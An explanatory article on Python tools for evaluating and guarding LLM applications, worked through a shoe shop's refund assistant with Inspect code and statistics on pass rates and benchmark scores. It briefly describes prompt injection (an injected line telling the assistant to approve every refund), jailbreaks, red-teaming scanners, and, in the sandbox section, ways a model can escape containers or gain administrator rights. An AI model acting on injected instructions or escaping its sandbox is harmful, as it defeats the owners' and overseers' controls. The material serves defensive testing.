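# Python Toolkits for Evaluating and Guarding Generative AI Applications

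## What evaluation harnesses and guardrails do in an application

Evaluation harnesses and guardrails are software that developers put around a language model when they build a product on it. An evaluation harness runs test cases against the model or the whole application, scores the results and records them. A guardrail is a check that runs while the application is in use and can block, change or flag an input, an output or an action. Open-source Python packages exist for both, and a team may install several for one product.

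After a meeting of more than 45 experts and practitioners in San Francisco, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that safety tools are new and multiplying quickly, and that they duplicate one another and often do not interoperate. They added that application developers are often the last link between a safety policy and what happens in practice. A small application shows the decisions those developers face.

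### One refund request

An online shoe shop runs a support assistant on its website. A customer writes that the boots that came last week are too tight and asks for a refund. The application's code searches the shop's policy document for passages similar to the message and finds a paragraph that allows a full refund on unworn goods within 30 days. This step is known as retrieval, and answering from retrieved text is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The code then sends the model a single prompt containing the shop's standing instructions, the policy paragraph, the customer's message and a description of a refund tool, an ordinary function that takes an order number and an amount.

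The model can only produce text. If the text is a reply, the code shows it to the customer. The text can also be a tool call, which is a structured line that names the refund function, the order and the sum of $80. In that case, the code runs the function and the payment system sends the money. The code then passes the result back to the model, which writes a reply confirming the refund. Developers call a model that can choose actions this way an agent, and the stored record of all the steps a trace.

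Even when nobody intends harm, the model may state the wrong deadline or refund $800. There are also two kinds of attack to plan for. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a line in the policy document telling it to approve every refund. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

### Before release

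While the shop's developer is still writing the assistant, the harness serves the same purpose as ordinary software tests. *deepeval 4.3.5* (Ip, 2026) gives a sample test for the DeepEval package that is close to the shop's case. A customer asks what happens if the shoes don't fit, the expected answer promises a 30-day full refund at no extra cost, and the test compares the assistant's answer with it. The assistant's wording will differ from run to run, so requiring an exact match would fail good answers. DeepEval therefore sends both texts to a judge model, a language model used as a scorer (the part of a harness that turns an output into a grade). The grade runs from 0 to 1, and in this example anything below 0.5 fails.

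That test checks only what the assistant says, so an assistant that explained the policy perfectly but sent the wrong amount would pass. Ip distinguishes end-to-end tests, which treat the application as a black box, from tests of a whole trace or of single steps such as retrieval and tool use. The shop needs some of each. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that refunds close after 14 days, an end-to-end test catches the error, but only a test of the retrieval step shows whether the search fetched an outdated paragraph or the model misread the right one.

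The same tests can also serve as a release gate, which stops a new version from shipping if a score falls below a set threshold. The harness runs them in continuous integration (CI), the automated service that rebuilds and tests software whenever somebody changes it. The 0.5 threshold in Ip's example applies to a single answer, so a gate also needs a pass rate for the whole set, such as 95 in 100. A careful developer would require a pass on every case that involves moving money.

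Chance matters more here than in ordinary software testing. If the assistant mishandles a certain request one time in ten, ten runs of that test case will still all pass about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A developer who wants to find such faults therefore has to repeat cases and pay for the repeats.

Red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission, looks for faults that the developer did not think to write a case for. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, sends prepared attacks to a model or a web address, generates ten outputs per prompt by default, and reports how many went wrong. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts scored as successful, so an attack that works but that the scorer misses counts as a failed attack. garak marks a row as failed if even one attempt produced unwanted behaviour, so readers need the rate as well as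 the verdict to distinguish a row with one bad output in 840 from a row with 800.

Microsoft's *PyRIT* is built for multi-turn attacks and human-led testing, and it can test a finished application over HTTP or by controlling a browser. Multi-turn attacks are useful for testing the refund assistant because a customer who wants money he is not owed will rarely stop at one message.

These tests should not issue real refunds, so the developer replaces the refund function with a stand-in that only records the call. If the model writes code or runs commands, the developer also runs the whole test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for the model's code and tool calls.

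### While the assistant is in use

After release, guardrails can act on the refund request at four points. They can check the customer's message before the model receives it, the retrieved policy text, the tool call before the code runs it, and the reply before the customer reads it. An injected instruction would appear in the policy text. By the time the reply exists, the code has already sent the $80, so a check on the reply can only stop the assistant from announcing the payment.

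The checks take a few forms. A detector is a rule or classifier that flags text in an unwanted category, such as injection attempts. A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. A validator checks that an output meets a stated condition, for instance that the refund is between zero and the price the customer paid. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of its NeMo Guardrails package, developers can use the package to block, alter or validate what users send and what the model returns.

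Some writers use the word "guardrail" more broadly. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) includes training, prompting and limits on how a model picks its words, along with external filters and checks on actions. It separates these layers because prompting cannot guarantee a behaviour, a distinction that is useful even under the narrower definition. If the shop's standing instructions forbid refunds above the purchase price, the model will probably comply, but three lines of code between the tool call and the payment system will block the excess every time.

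Ramnauth and colleagues also object that frameworks of this type mostly judge one input or output at a time, although harm may build up over a conversation. For example, a customer talks the refund assistant into a $40 partial refund on an $80 order, then comes back for a second and a third. Each refund passes a validator that compares its amount with the price. Only a check that adds up earlier refunds on the order will stop the third, so the developer has to give the guardrail access to the order history.

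The traces of all this supply the next round of tests. Ip describes a loop in which human reviewers turn failing traces into "goldens", DeepEval's name for the entries in a test dataset. The loop runs through Confident AI, the commercial platform that DeepEval's makers sell, but a developer can do the same by hand. Once the shop finds the triple refund in its logs, that conversation becomes a permanent test case, and no later version should ship without passing it. Some failures are hard to find, however, because a customer who was owed a refund but gave up after a polite refusal leaves a trace that looks like any successful conversation.

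### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector can miss attacks or flag harmless messages, so describing its errors takes more than one figure. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 10,000 messages in a month, 100 of them injection or jailbreak attempts, and a detector checks them all. The numbers below are invented.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (100 messages) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
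| Harmless (9,900 messages) | 198 false positives | 9,702 true negatives |

Recall is the share of truly unwanted items that the detector catches:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 90 / 100 = 90%

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags:

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 198 / 9,900 = 2%

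Although both figures look respectable, only 90 of the 288 messages that the detector flagged were attacks, so more than two-thirds of the people it stopped had done nothing wrong. The detector's precision is therefore 90 / 288, or about 31%, and it depends on how common attacks are. With 10 attacks in the month instead of 100, the same detector would have a precision of about 4%. A developer comparing two products should therefore ask for recall and false positive rate measured on the same data, then use them to estimate precision for the shop's own traffic.

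Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a message counts as an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Ramnauth and colleagues criticize moderation classifiers in general for the same problem, saying their settings lead either to missed harm or to needless refusals. Adding more detectors does not remove this tradeoff. If three detectors each have a 2% false positive rate and err independently, together they wrongly stop almost 6% of harmless messages, and each may add to the customer's wait. The number of additional attacks they catch is harder to predict, because classifiers trained on similar examples may well miss the same attacks.

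### A sample beforehand, a decision every time

An evaluation uses a sample of requests to estimate how an application performs. If the assistant handles 300 test requests without a failure, and those requests resemble a random sample of real ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At 20,000 requests a month, that could still mean as many as 200 failures. The random-sample condition is also hard to meet, because developers write test cases from imagination and past problems, and an attacker who finds one message that works will send it again.

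A guardrail checks every request that passes through it, while a harness tests only a sample, but the guardrail has less information to work with. The harness usually has a correct answer on file, such as "30-day full refund", that someone wrote for the question. The guardrail has only the live message and must return a verdict in the time a customer will wait. Guardrails also fail in their own ways, as the table shows, so they need evaluation too. A developer can learn a guardrail's recall and false positive rate only by running labelled examples through it. The same guard model can serve as a scorer in testing and as a filter in use.

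Assurance is a justified claim, backed by evidence others can check, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. Neither a good score nor an active filter amounts to assurance. The evidence needed depends largely on the requirement. For example, a cap in the payment code can almost by itself support the claim that the assistant never pays back more than the customer paid. No similar code can support the claim that the assistant never misleads a customer about the policy, so the shop would have to rely on samples and imperfect checks.

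### Testing a model and testing an application

Some harnesses test only the model. The research group EleutherAI uses published prompts in its benchmark software so that results are comparable between papers, according to its *Language Model Evaluation Harness*. Such a harness helps the shop's developer choose between two models, but it doesn't test whether the search step fetches the current policy or whether the refund function accepts a negative amount, because neither is part of the model.

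François and colleagues argue that safety belongs to the whole system at least as much as to the model. A practical reason to agree is that, by their account, most closed models offered over the internet have built-in safety mechanisms, such as filters on input and output. A developer who tests such a service therefore measures the model and filters together. Moving the assistant to a model that the shop runs on its own machines can remove those filters, and the old test results would then no longer apply. The provider can also change its model without warning, which is a good reason to run the gate on a schedule as well as after each code change.

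Testing the model alone misses even more in red teaming. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 products, advises buyers to check whether a tool can attack the real application and whether it covers injection through documents, web pages and tools. A scanner that attacks only the base model never reaches the shop's policy document. The base model still matters, because one that resists injected instructions leaves less for the guardrails to catch, but its score is only part of the evidence about the assistant.

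### The packages

The table lists the main Python packages, with shorter entries for the last eight. Several packages take a "target", the model or application under test.

| Package | Developed by | Job | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Evaluating models and agents | Test samples, steps to run, a scorer | Scores and a log of each sample |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | Benchmarking models | A model and a list of benchmarks | A score for each benchmark |
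| DeepEval | Confident AI | Testing applications | Test cases or traces | A score from 0 to 1, a reason, pass or fail |
| Ragas | Vibrant Labs | Scoring applications, RAG especially | User input and response | A score and a reason |
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning for known weaknesses | A target | Failure rates, a report, a log of successful attacks |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Scripted and multi-turn attacks | A target and an attack goal | Recorded conversations with scores |
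| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | Rules for conversations and actions | Messages and a rule file | Messages passed, changed or blocked |
| Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI | Validating inputs and outputs | Text or structured data, and validators | Validated output or an error |
| LlamaFirewall | Meta | Detecting attacks on agents | Messages, traces or generated code | A decision to allow or block |
| LLM Guard | Protect AI | Scanning prompts and replies | Text | Cleaned text, a verdict, a risk score |
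| HELM | Stanford University | Benchmarking models | A model and test scenarios | Several measures per scenario |
| LightEval | Hugging Face | Benchmarking models | A model and tasks | Scores and per-sample detail |
| TruLens | Snowflake | Tracing and scoring applications | Application runs | Traces with scores |
| Phoenix | Arize AI | Tracing and scoring applications | Traces | Searchable traces with scores |
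| MLflow | Databricks and outside contributors | Tracking experiments and evaluations | Runs, traces and test data | Stored, comparable results |
| Langfuse | Langfuse | Logging through a server with a Python client | Traces | Stored traces, scores, test sets |
| Giskard | Giskard | Testing agents | An application and test scenarios | Test results |
| Presidio | Microsoft | Finding and masking personal data | Text | Located items and masked text |

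How actively a package is maintained matters to anyone about to build a release gate on it, and the projects differ a good deal. Inspect releases new versions most often. The release history in UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows ten versions in September 2026 alone, so a team comparing scores over time should record the version beside each result. DeepEval reached version 4.3.5 on 24 November, and PyRIT had reached 1.2.1 by early December. Agent Security Index dates garak's latest release to 16 October and Giskard's to 25 October, and reports code changes to both in November.

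Other toolkits release new versions more slowly. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) came out on 11 May. NeMo Guardrails released version 0.22.0 on 22 May, according to the copy of its changelog in GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026). In June, the security company Snyk's *guardrails-ai* page rated the maintenance of Guardrails AI as healthy, with a release a week earlier. It also warned that someone had published compromised versions of the package.

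It is doubtful whether Ragas is still actively maintained. Ragas (2026) dates version 0.4.3 to 13 January, and Ragas' *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations* still showed it as the newest version in mid-November. The software directory dev.co dated the repository's last update to 24 February. The existing metrics may still be correct after ten months without a release, but a developer who finds a bug in them may have to fix it alone. A listing in a public catalogue is not proof of quality either, since the page for OECD's *Inspect* entry carries a notice that the organisation neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists.

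Promptfoo, now owned by OpenAI, is common in the same pipelines, but the table omits it because it runs on Node.js and is not a Python library. Agent Security Index suggests it for teams that want evaluation and red teaming in a single open-source tool that runs in CI. It counted about 27,000 GitHub stars for Promptfoo, the most of the ten open-source projects it compared.

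## Evaluating models and agents with Inspect

Inspect is a general-purpose evaluation harness. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, released it as open source in May 2024. It can test a model on its own with a list of exam questions, or give an agent a Linux machine and a goal. For the shoe shop, its main advantage is that the developer defines success, which can depend on what the order database contains after the conversation ends.

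Developers write an Inspect evaluation as a task, which the Institute's guide describes as a combination of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of samples, or test cases. Each sample normally has an input and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver produces an answer to each input, and the scorer judges that answer against the target.

The simplest solver, `generate()`, sends the input to the model once and keeps the reply. Developers can also chain solvers, so that one adds standing instructions and the next calls the model. A solver can also be an agent or call the shop's own code. Developers can therefore use the same dataset and scorer to test a bare model first and the finished assistant later.

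### A task for the refund assistant

In the task below, a small file stands in for the order database. It lists each order number with the sum refunded so far, in whole dollars.

```python
import json

from inspect_ai.util import sandbox
from inspect_ai.tool import tool, ToolError
from inspect_ai.solver import TaskState
from inspect_ai.scorer import (
    accuracy, stderr, scorer, Score, Target, CORRECT, INCORRECT,
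)
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai.agent import react
from inspect_ai import Task, task

@tool
def refund():
    async def execute(order: str, amount: int):
        """Refund money to the customer.

Args:
            order: Order number
            amount: Sum in whole dollars
        """
        orders = json.loads(await sandbox().read_file("orders.json"))
        if order not in orders:
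            raise ToolError("No such order")
        orders[order] += amount
        await sandbox().write_file("orders.json", json.dumps(orders))
        return f"Refunded ${amount} on order {order}"

    return execute

@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def order_state():
    async def score(state: TaskState, target: Target):
        found = json.loads(await sandbox().read_file("orders.json"))
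        correct = found == json.loads(target.text)
        return Score(
            value=CORRECT if correct else INCORRECT,
            answer=json.dumps(found),
            explanation=state.output.completion,
        )

    return score

@task
def refunds():
    return Task(
        dataset=[
            Sample(
                input=(
                    "Order 1042: boots, $80, delivered 7 days ago. "
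                    "Order 1043: sandals, $40, delivered 7 days ago. "
                    "Customer: the boots are too tight and I haven't "
                    "worn them. Can I have my money back?"
                ),
                files={"orders.json": '{"1042": 0, "1043": 0}'},
                target='{"1042": 80, "1043": 0}',
            ),
        ],
        solver=react(
            prompt=(
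                "You are a shoe shop's support assistant. Unworn goods "
                "qualify for a full refund within 30 days of delivery."
            ),
            tools=[refund()],
        ),
        scorer=order_state(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=30,
        time_limit=300,
    )
```

The developer saves this as `refunds.py` and runs `inspect eval refunds.py` with the name of a model. Inspect starts a container (an isolated environment with its own files) and writes `orders.json` into it with both refunds at zero. Then `react()`, a built-in agent, sends the model the input and a description of the refund tool. It lets the model call the tool and read the result repeatedly until the model submits a final answer.

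If the model calls `refund()` for $80 on order 1042, the function adds 80 to that order's entry and rewrites the file. After the agent finishes, the scorer `order_state()` reads the file and compares it with the target. This follows the pattern in the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers*, where a scorer takes the finished sample's state and the target and returns a score with an optional explanation.

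A real test set would have many more samples, including some where the file should stay unchanged, for example because the customer has worn the boots or asked for a refund on day 45. An assistant that refunds everybody would fail these samples. The set also needs samples where a refund is due, because an assistant that never gives refunds would pass all the others.

### Scoring the database and not the reply

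The obvious alternative, searching the reply for the right words, can misgrade answers. Inspect's built-in `includes()` scorer marks an answer correct if the target text appears anywhere in it. With "refunded $80" as the target, "We have not refunded $80" would pass and "Your eighty dollars are on their way" would fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* gives a similar example, in which a scorer treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers.

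A judge model would handle the wording better, although judge models also make errors. But no judge can determine from the reply alone what the assistant paid out, which the file records. Because the scorer compares the whole file, it also detects when an assistant refunds $80 on the sandals.

The final state doesn't show how the assistant reached it. The `refund()` tool above accepts negative amounts, so an assistant that paid out $800 and then "refunded" minus $720 would leave a correct file, though in a real shop the customer might have kept the $800. The file also doesn't show whether the assistant told the customer the wrong deadline. A task can have several scorers, so the developer can catch the first fault by scoring the list of tool calls and the second by scoring the reply.

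### Tools, sandboxes and limits

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, the code of tools and scorers still runs in the main evaluation process when `sandbox="docker"` is set, and only the work they request through the `sandbox()` function runs in the container. The `refund()` tool above is harmless because it touches only `orders.json`. If the developer pasted in the shop's production refund function, it would run on the developer's own machine with any payment credentials available there.

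If the developer does not supply a Docker Compose file (a text file that describes the containers), Inspect generates one that blocks the container's network access. A custom file replaces the generated one entirely, and Compose allows outbound internet access by default. A developer who adds a file only to raise the memory limit therefore also gives the container internet access, unless the file includes `network_mode: none`.

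A model can also escape a container through files on the host machine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 0.3.280, released on 14 October 2026, began blocking Docker configurations that let a container write to those files. A container with special privileges or access to Docker's control socket can still reach the host. The institute also warns developers not to rely on a restricted user account inside the container, because a capable model may gain administrator rights there. One of Inspect's sandbox types, `local`, provides no isolation.

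How much isolation an agent needs depends on what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: the tools the model may use, the protection of the host machine, and the connections to other systems. The toolkit has plugins for Docker Compose, for Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines) and for Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines and is meant for high-risk evaluations. At the time of writing, the Institute worried mainly about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but it was increasingly running evaluations that deliberately test whether an agent can escape. The refund assistant cannot run code, so a Docker container without a network is enough.

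In 2026, agents under evaluation reached live systems when testers had misconfigured the environments. A harness makes isolation possible but does not guarantee it. Developers should test the sandbox before the model uses it, for instance by trying to open an outside web address from inside the container. They should also check every tool for calls that bypass the container.

Agents can also get stuck, repeating a failed step or waiting on a command that never ends. Inspect can cap each sample's messages, model calls, tokens, cost or time. The example stops at 30 messages or five minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* recommends that developers who set a `working_limit` also limit total time. The `working_limit` excludes time spent waiting, for example for a busy model provider, so a sample can run far longer than that limit.

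Inspect still scores a sample that hits a limit, and the UK AI Security Institute expects nearly all such samples to count as incorrect. That expectation does not hold for a scorer that reads a database. Suppose the assistant refunds the $80 in its third message and then repeats itself until the limit. The sample passes because the database is correct, even though the customer never got a proper reply. If the correct outcome is no refund, an assistant that stalls from the first message also passes. The developer should count the samples that hit a limit separately.

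### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose the shop now has 200 independent test cases and the assistant passes 160 of them, or 80%. Another 200 cases drawn from the same source would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a pass rate p on n independent cases it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

and the 95% interval runs about 1.96 standard errors to either side:

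0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.0283 ≈ 74.5% to 85.5%

This result is consistent with a true pass rate of either 76% or 84%. The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases, or 800 here.

The `stderr()` metric in the example reports the standard error next to the accuracy. For pass/fail scores, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval, which Inspect computes with `ci_wilson()`. For 160 passes out of 200, this interval is about 73.9% to 85.0%, close to the result of the simple formula based on the standard error. The choice matters more when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If the assistant passed 198 of the 200, the simple formula would give an impossible upper limit of 100.4%, while the Wilson interval would run from 96.4% to 99.7%.

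Developers mostly want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. The UK AI Security Institute suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap, but this method is insensitive when both models were run on the same cases. Suppose the new version passes 168 cases and the old one 160. If the developer treats the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +11.5 percentage points, which leaves it unclear which version is better.

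The two versions can also be compared case by case. If the new version fixed ten failures and broke two cases that used to pass, the other 188 cases don't show which version is better, and their difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. The interval for the difference shrinks to roughly 0.7 to 7.3 points. The improvement is probably real, and the two newly broken cases are the ones to read first.

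### Repeated runs of one question

To allow for chance, Inspect can repeat the whole dataset in several runs, called epochs. With 40 cases and five epochs, the shop would have 200 results, but even if 160 of them passed, the earlier interval might not apply.

That would be wrong, because five runs of one question are not five independent cases. If the assistant misreads the policy on gifts, it will probably fail the gift question all five times, and the last four failures will add almost no information about how it handles other requests. Repeats show how consistently the assistant handles the questions in the test set, but they can't replace missing questions.

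The size of the error depends on how alike the runs are. Let n be the number of cases, K the runs of each, and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same case, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Then

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / (nK) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) )

With 40 cases, five runs each and an 80% pass rate, this gives:

| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Standard error | 95% interval |
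|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 points | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 70.4% to 89.6% |
| 1 | 6.3 points | 67.6% to 92.4% |

In the bottom row, 32 cases always pass and eight always fail, so the shop learns no more about the overall pass rate from 200 runs than it would from running each of the 40 cases once.

Inspect avoids the mistake by default. It averages each sample's epochs before computing metrics over the samples, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains, so the standard error is calculated from 40 averages. If a developer switches this averaging off, `stderr()` receives all 200 results and by default treats them as separate cases.

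If the developer wrote ten phrasings of the gift question, the assistant may well pass or fail them together. To account for related samples like these, the developer can label each sample by policy rule and set `stderr(cluster="rule")`, which makes Inspect calculate a clustered standard error.

Repeats are still worth paying for when consistency matters, but the developer has to choose how to combine the results. Inspect offers `pass_at_k`, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and `pass_k`, the probability that all k succeed. If the assistant gets a case right nine times in ten, then over five attempts `pass_at_k` is 99.999% (1 − 0.1^5) and `pass_k` is 59% (0.9^5). `pass_at_k` makes sense for a program that can try five answers and keep one that works, but a shop that cannot take back bad refunds should use `pass_k`.

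### Missing results and saved logs

A pass rate also depends on which results Inspect counts. A sample may have no score because the model provider is offline, a container crashes, or a judge model returns output without a grade. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one with an error during scoring and one that the judge failed to grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because only two samples have a score. By default the first error stops the run, so this result is possible only if the developer has set Inspect to continue after errors.

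Leaving out broken runs is fair if they break at random, but long conversations are more likely to crash or confuse a judge, and the assistant probably also handles them worst. If 20 of the shop's 200 cases were missing and the assistant passed 160 of the remaining 180, the accuracy would be 89%. Counting the missing cases as failures would give 80%. Inspect records how many samples it scored, and anyone who reports the percentage should report that number too.

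Inspect saves each run as a log with the inputs, outputs, targets, scores, errors and token use. Another person can then use the `inspect score` command to grade the same outputs with a different scorer, without paying for new answers. By default, the command adds the new scores beside the old ones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow*, which also shows how to grade one log with four different judge models. If the four models disagree about the shop's replies, the developer learns that the score depends on the judge.

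Inspect normally removes the container when the refund task ends, so a scorer that reads `orders.json` from it can't re-score the task later. The example therefore copies the final file into the score's `answer` field, where anyone reading the log can compare it with the target. If others will run new scorers on the file, the solver should also save a copy in the sample's metadata before it finishes, as the Institute recommends for information that later scoring will need.

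The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect score* warns that the `inspect score` command runs code named in the log and should only be used on logs from a trusted source. Two releases in late October 2026 reduced what Inspect loads from a log automatically. To guard against unnoticed changes to results, Inspect also records who excluded a sample from the metrics with `inspect log exclude` and why, and it keeps the earlier score in the sample's history.

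### Who uses Inspect, and what it leaves out

Two of the best-known independent evaluators of advanced models use Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has built its own cloud platform on it, and a member of METR's technical staff calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. Both accounts come from *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, an announcement by the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute has an interest in reporting good news, but METR's statement comes from a named employee. The Institute also reports more than 240 contributors to the code.

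A companion package, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations of coding, reasoning, knowledge and agents' use of tools. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it. By version 0.30.0 (23 November), the project accepted code only from pre-approved contributors and asked everyone else to report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026). The developer still has to write test cases for the shop's refund policy, since none of these evaluations contains it.

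Running evaluations at the Institute's scale takes much more than the package. In 2026 it published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its system, because teams that attempt serious evaluation tend to build the same infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. The UK AI Security Institute divides the work into five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | The framework for writing and running tests, with Inspect as its base |
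| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the evaluation |
| Connect | A link between researchers and model providers that records calls and controls spending |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power, and a route to a deployed application |
| Scale | Supercomputer capacity for hosting the largest models with downloadable weights |

Inspect covers most of the first layer and part of the second. A shop with one assistant doesn't need a supercomputer, but it does need something from the third layer, because a release gate that runs 200 agent conversations after every code change can produce a large bill. Inspect's `cost_limit` applies to each sample separately and works only after the developer has entered the model's prices. To cap its monthly total, the shop has to use the provider's account settings or add its own software.

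## How lm-evaluation-harness computes a benchmark score

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that many people use to test many models. Inspect users decide what counts as success, but most lm-evaluation-harness users want the definition everyone else used so that they can compare scores. The package keeps that definition in a task file. The task file below is for an invented set of school science questions.

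```yaml
task: school_science
dataset_path: my_org/school_science
test_split: test
fewshot_split: train
num_fewshot: 5
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: choices
doc_to_target: answer
metric_list:
  - metric: acc
  - metric: acc_norm
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The `doc_to_text` line is the prompt template, which the harness fills in with the question from each row of the dataset. With `num_fewshot: 5`, the harness puts five solved questions before the real one to show the model what an answer should look like. The next two `doc_to` lines name the columns that hold the possible answers and the right one, and `metric_list` sets how the score is calculated.

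According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, the harness turns each dataset row into one or more requests to the model, collects the responses and cleans them up with optional filters. It then scores each response against the right answer and combines the scores into a single figure with a standard error.

### Probabilities and written answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. The harness can use these probabilities without having the model write anything. In a multiple-choice task it adds each possible answer to the prompt in turn and computes

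log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

where each probability takes into account the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model gives "sun" a probability of 0.02 and then "light" 0.9, the word "sunlight" has a probability of 0.018 and a log-probability of about −4.0. The answer with the highest total is the model's choice.

The other method is to have the model write its answer and then extract it from the text with a filter, such as a pattern that matches "The answer is" followed by a number. With this pattern, a model that correctly answers "That makes 42" gets no point. A task can apply several filters to the same outputs and report a score for each, which shows how many failures were due only to format.

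The two methods can give the same model different scores on the same question. In its 2023 post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, describes a model that ranks the correct letter above the other three but whose most probable next token is "Zygote". The model gets the point if the harness compares only the four letters, but not if the model has to write the answer.

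Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop the harness, point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that many companies that sell access to models over the internet don't release the probabilities. Anyone testing such a model has to use written answers, and should be wary of comparing the result with a probability-based score for a downloadable model.

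The harness's scoring guide states that tasks with written answers have no default metric, while LM Evaluation Harness' *Your first task* states that the harness applies exact matching automatically, so it is safer to name the metric in the file. If a developer asks for 64 runs of each such question, the harness scores only the first unless the file also contains `reduction: mean`. Inspect averages repeated runs by default.

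### Correcting for the length of an answer

Suppose a question asks what supplies a plant's energy, and the options include the two below. The log-probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Log-probability | Length | Log-probability per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sunlight | −4.0 | 8 bytes | −0.50 |
| B: the minerals in the soil | −6.0 | 24 bytes | −0.25 |

The model picks A by the raw total, because −4.0 is higher than −6.0 (a probability of about 1.8% against 0.25%). It picks B by the score per byte, because −0.25 is higher than −0.50. Scoring per byte therefore turns a right answer into a wrong one, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

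The harness reports both results. EleutherAI's *Multiple choice normalization* defines `acc` as accuracy by the raw total and `acc_norm` as accuracy after dividing that total by the number of bytes, which in plain English text is the number of characters. Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so without the division long answers tend to lose even when they are right. On another question, where the long answer was correct, the division could make it win.

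EleutherAI left out the simpler option of dividing by the number of tokens because models split text in different ways. Two models could give every possible sentence the same probability and still get different scores.

*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that dividing by length frequently replaces the bias towards short answers with one towards long answers. The plant example suggests why. After "the minerals in the", the word "soil" is easy to guess, and easy endings improve a long answer's average without making the answer more correct. The paper proposes a different rule that starts from an explicit assumption about how long answers usually are and requires no extra model computation.

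Another option is to subtract the answer's log-probability without the question, which measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. This requires an extra request per answer. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI used this method on three benchmarks when evaluating GPT-3 and gave no reason for choosing those three except that it improved performance.

None of these rules is right for every benchmark, so the developer should choose one before seeing the results. Reporting the higher of `acc` and `acc_norm` after running the task slightly inflates the model's score in a way readers can't see.

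### Three scores on one benchmark

In 2023 the choice of method caused a public puzzle. Hugging Face ran a leaderboard of downloadable models on top of EleutherAI's harness, and one of its tests was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face then ran three programs for the same benchmark on the same models:

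| Model | Original MMLU code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM had the model write a letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed slightly, such as in whether the subject appeared in the first line.

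The third method lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points, which put it behind Falcon-40B, but raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by seven. GPT-NeoX-20B did hardly better than guessing by the other two methods. A plausible explanation is that weaker models can recognise a sensible sentence before they can handle lettered options. EleutherAI's contributors then changed the harness to match the original code, so a 2023 MMLU score from lm-evaluation-harness could have been computed in either of two quite different ways, depending on the version.

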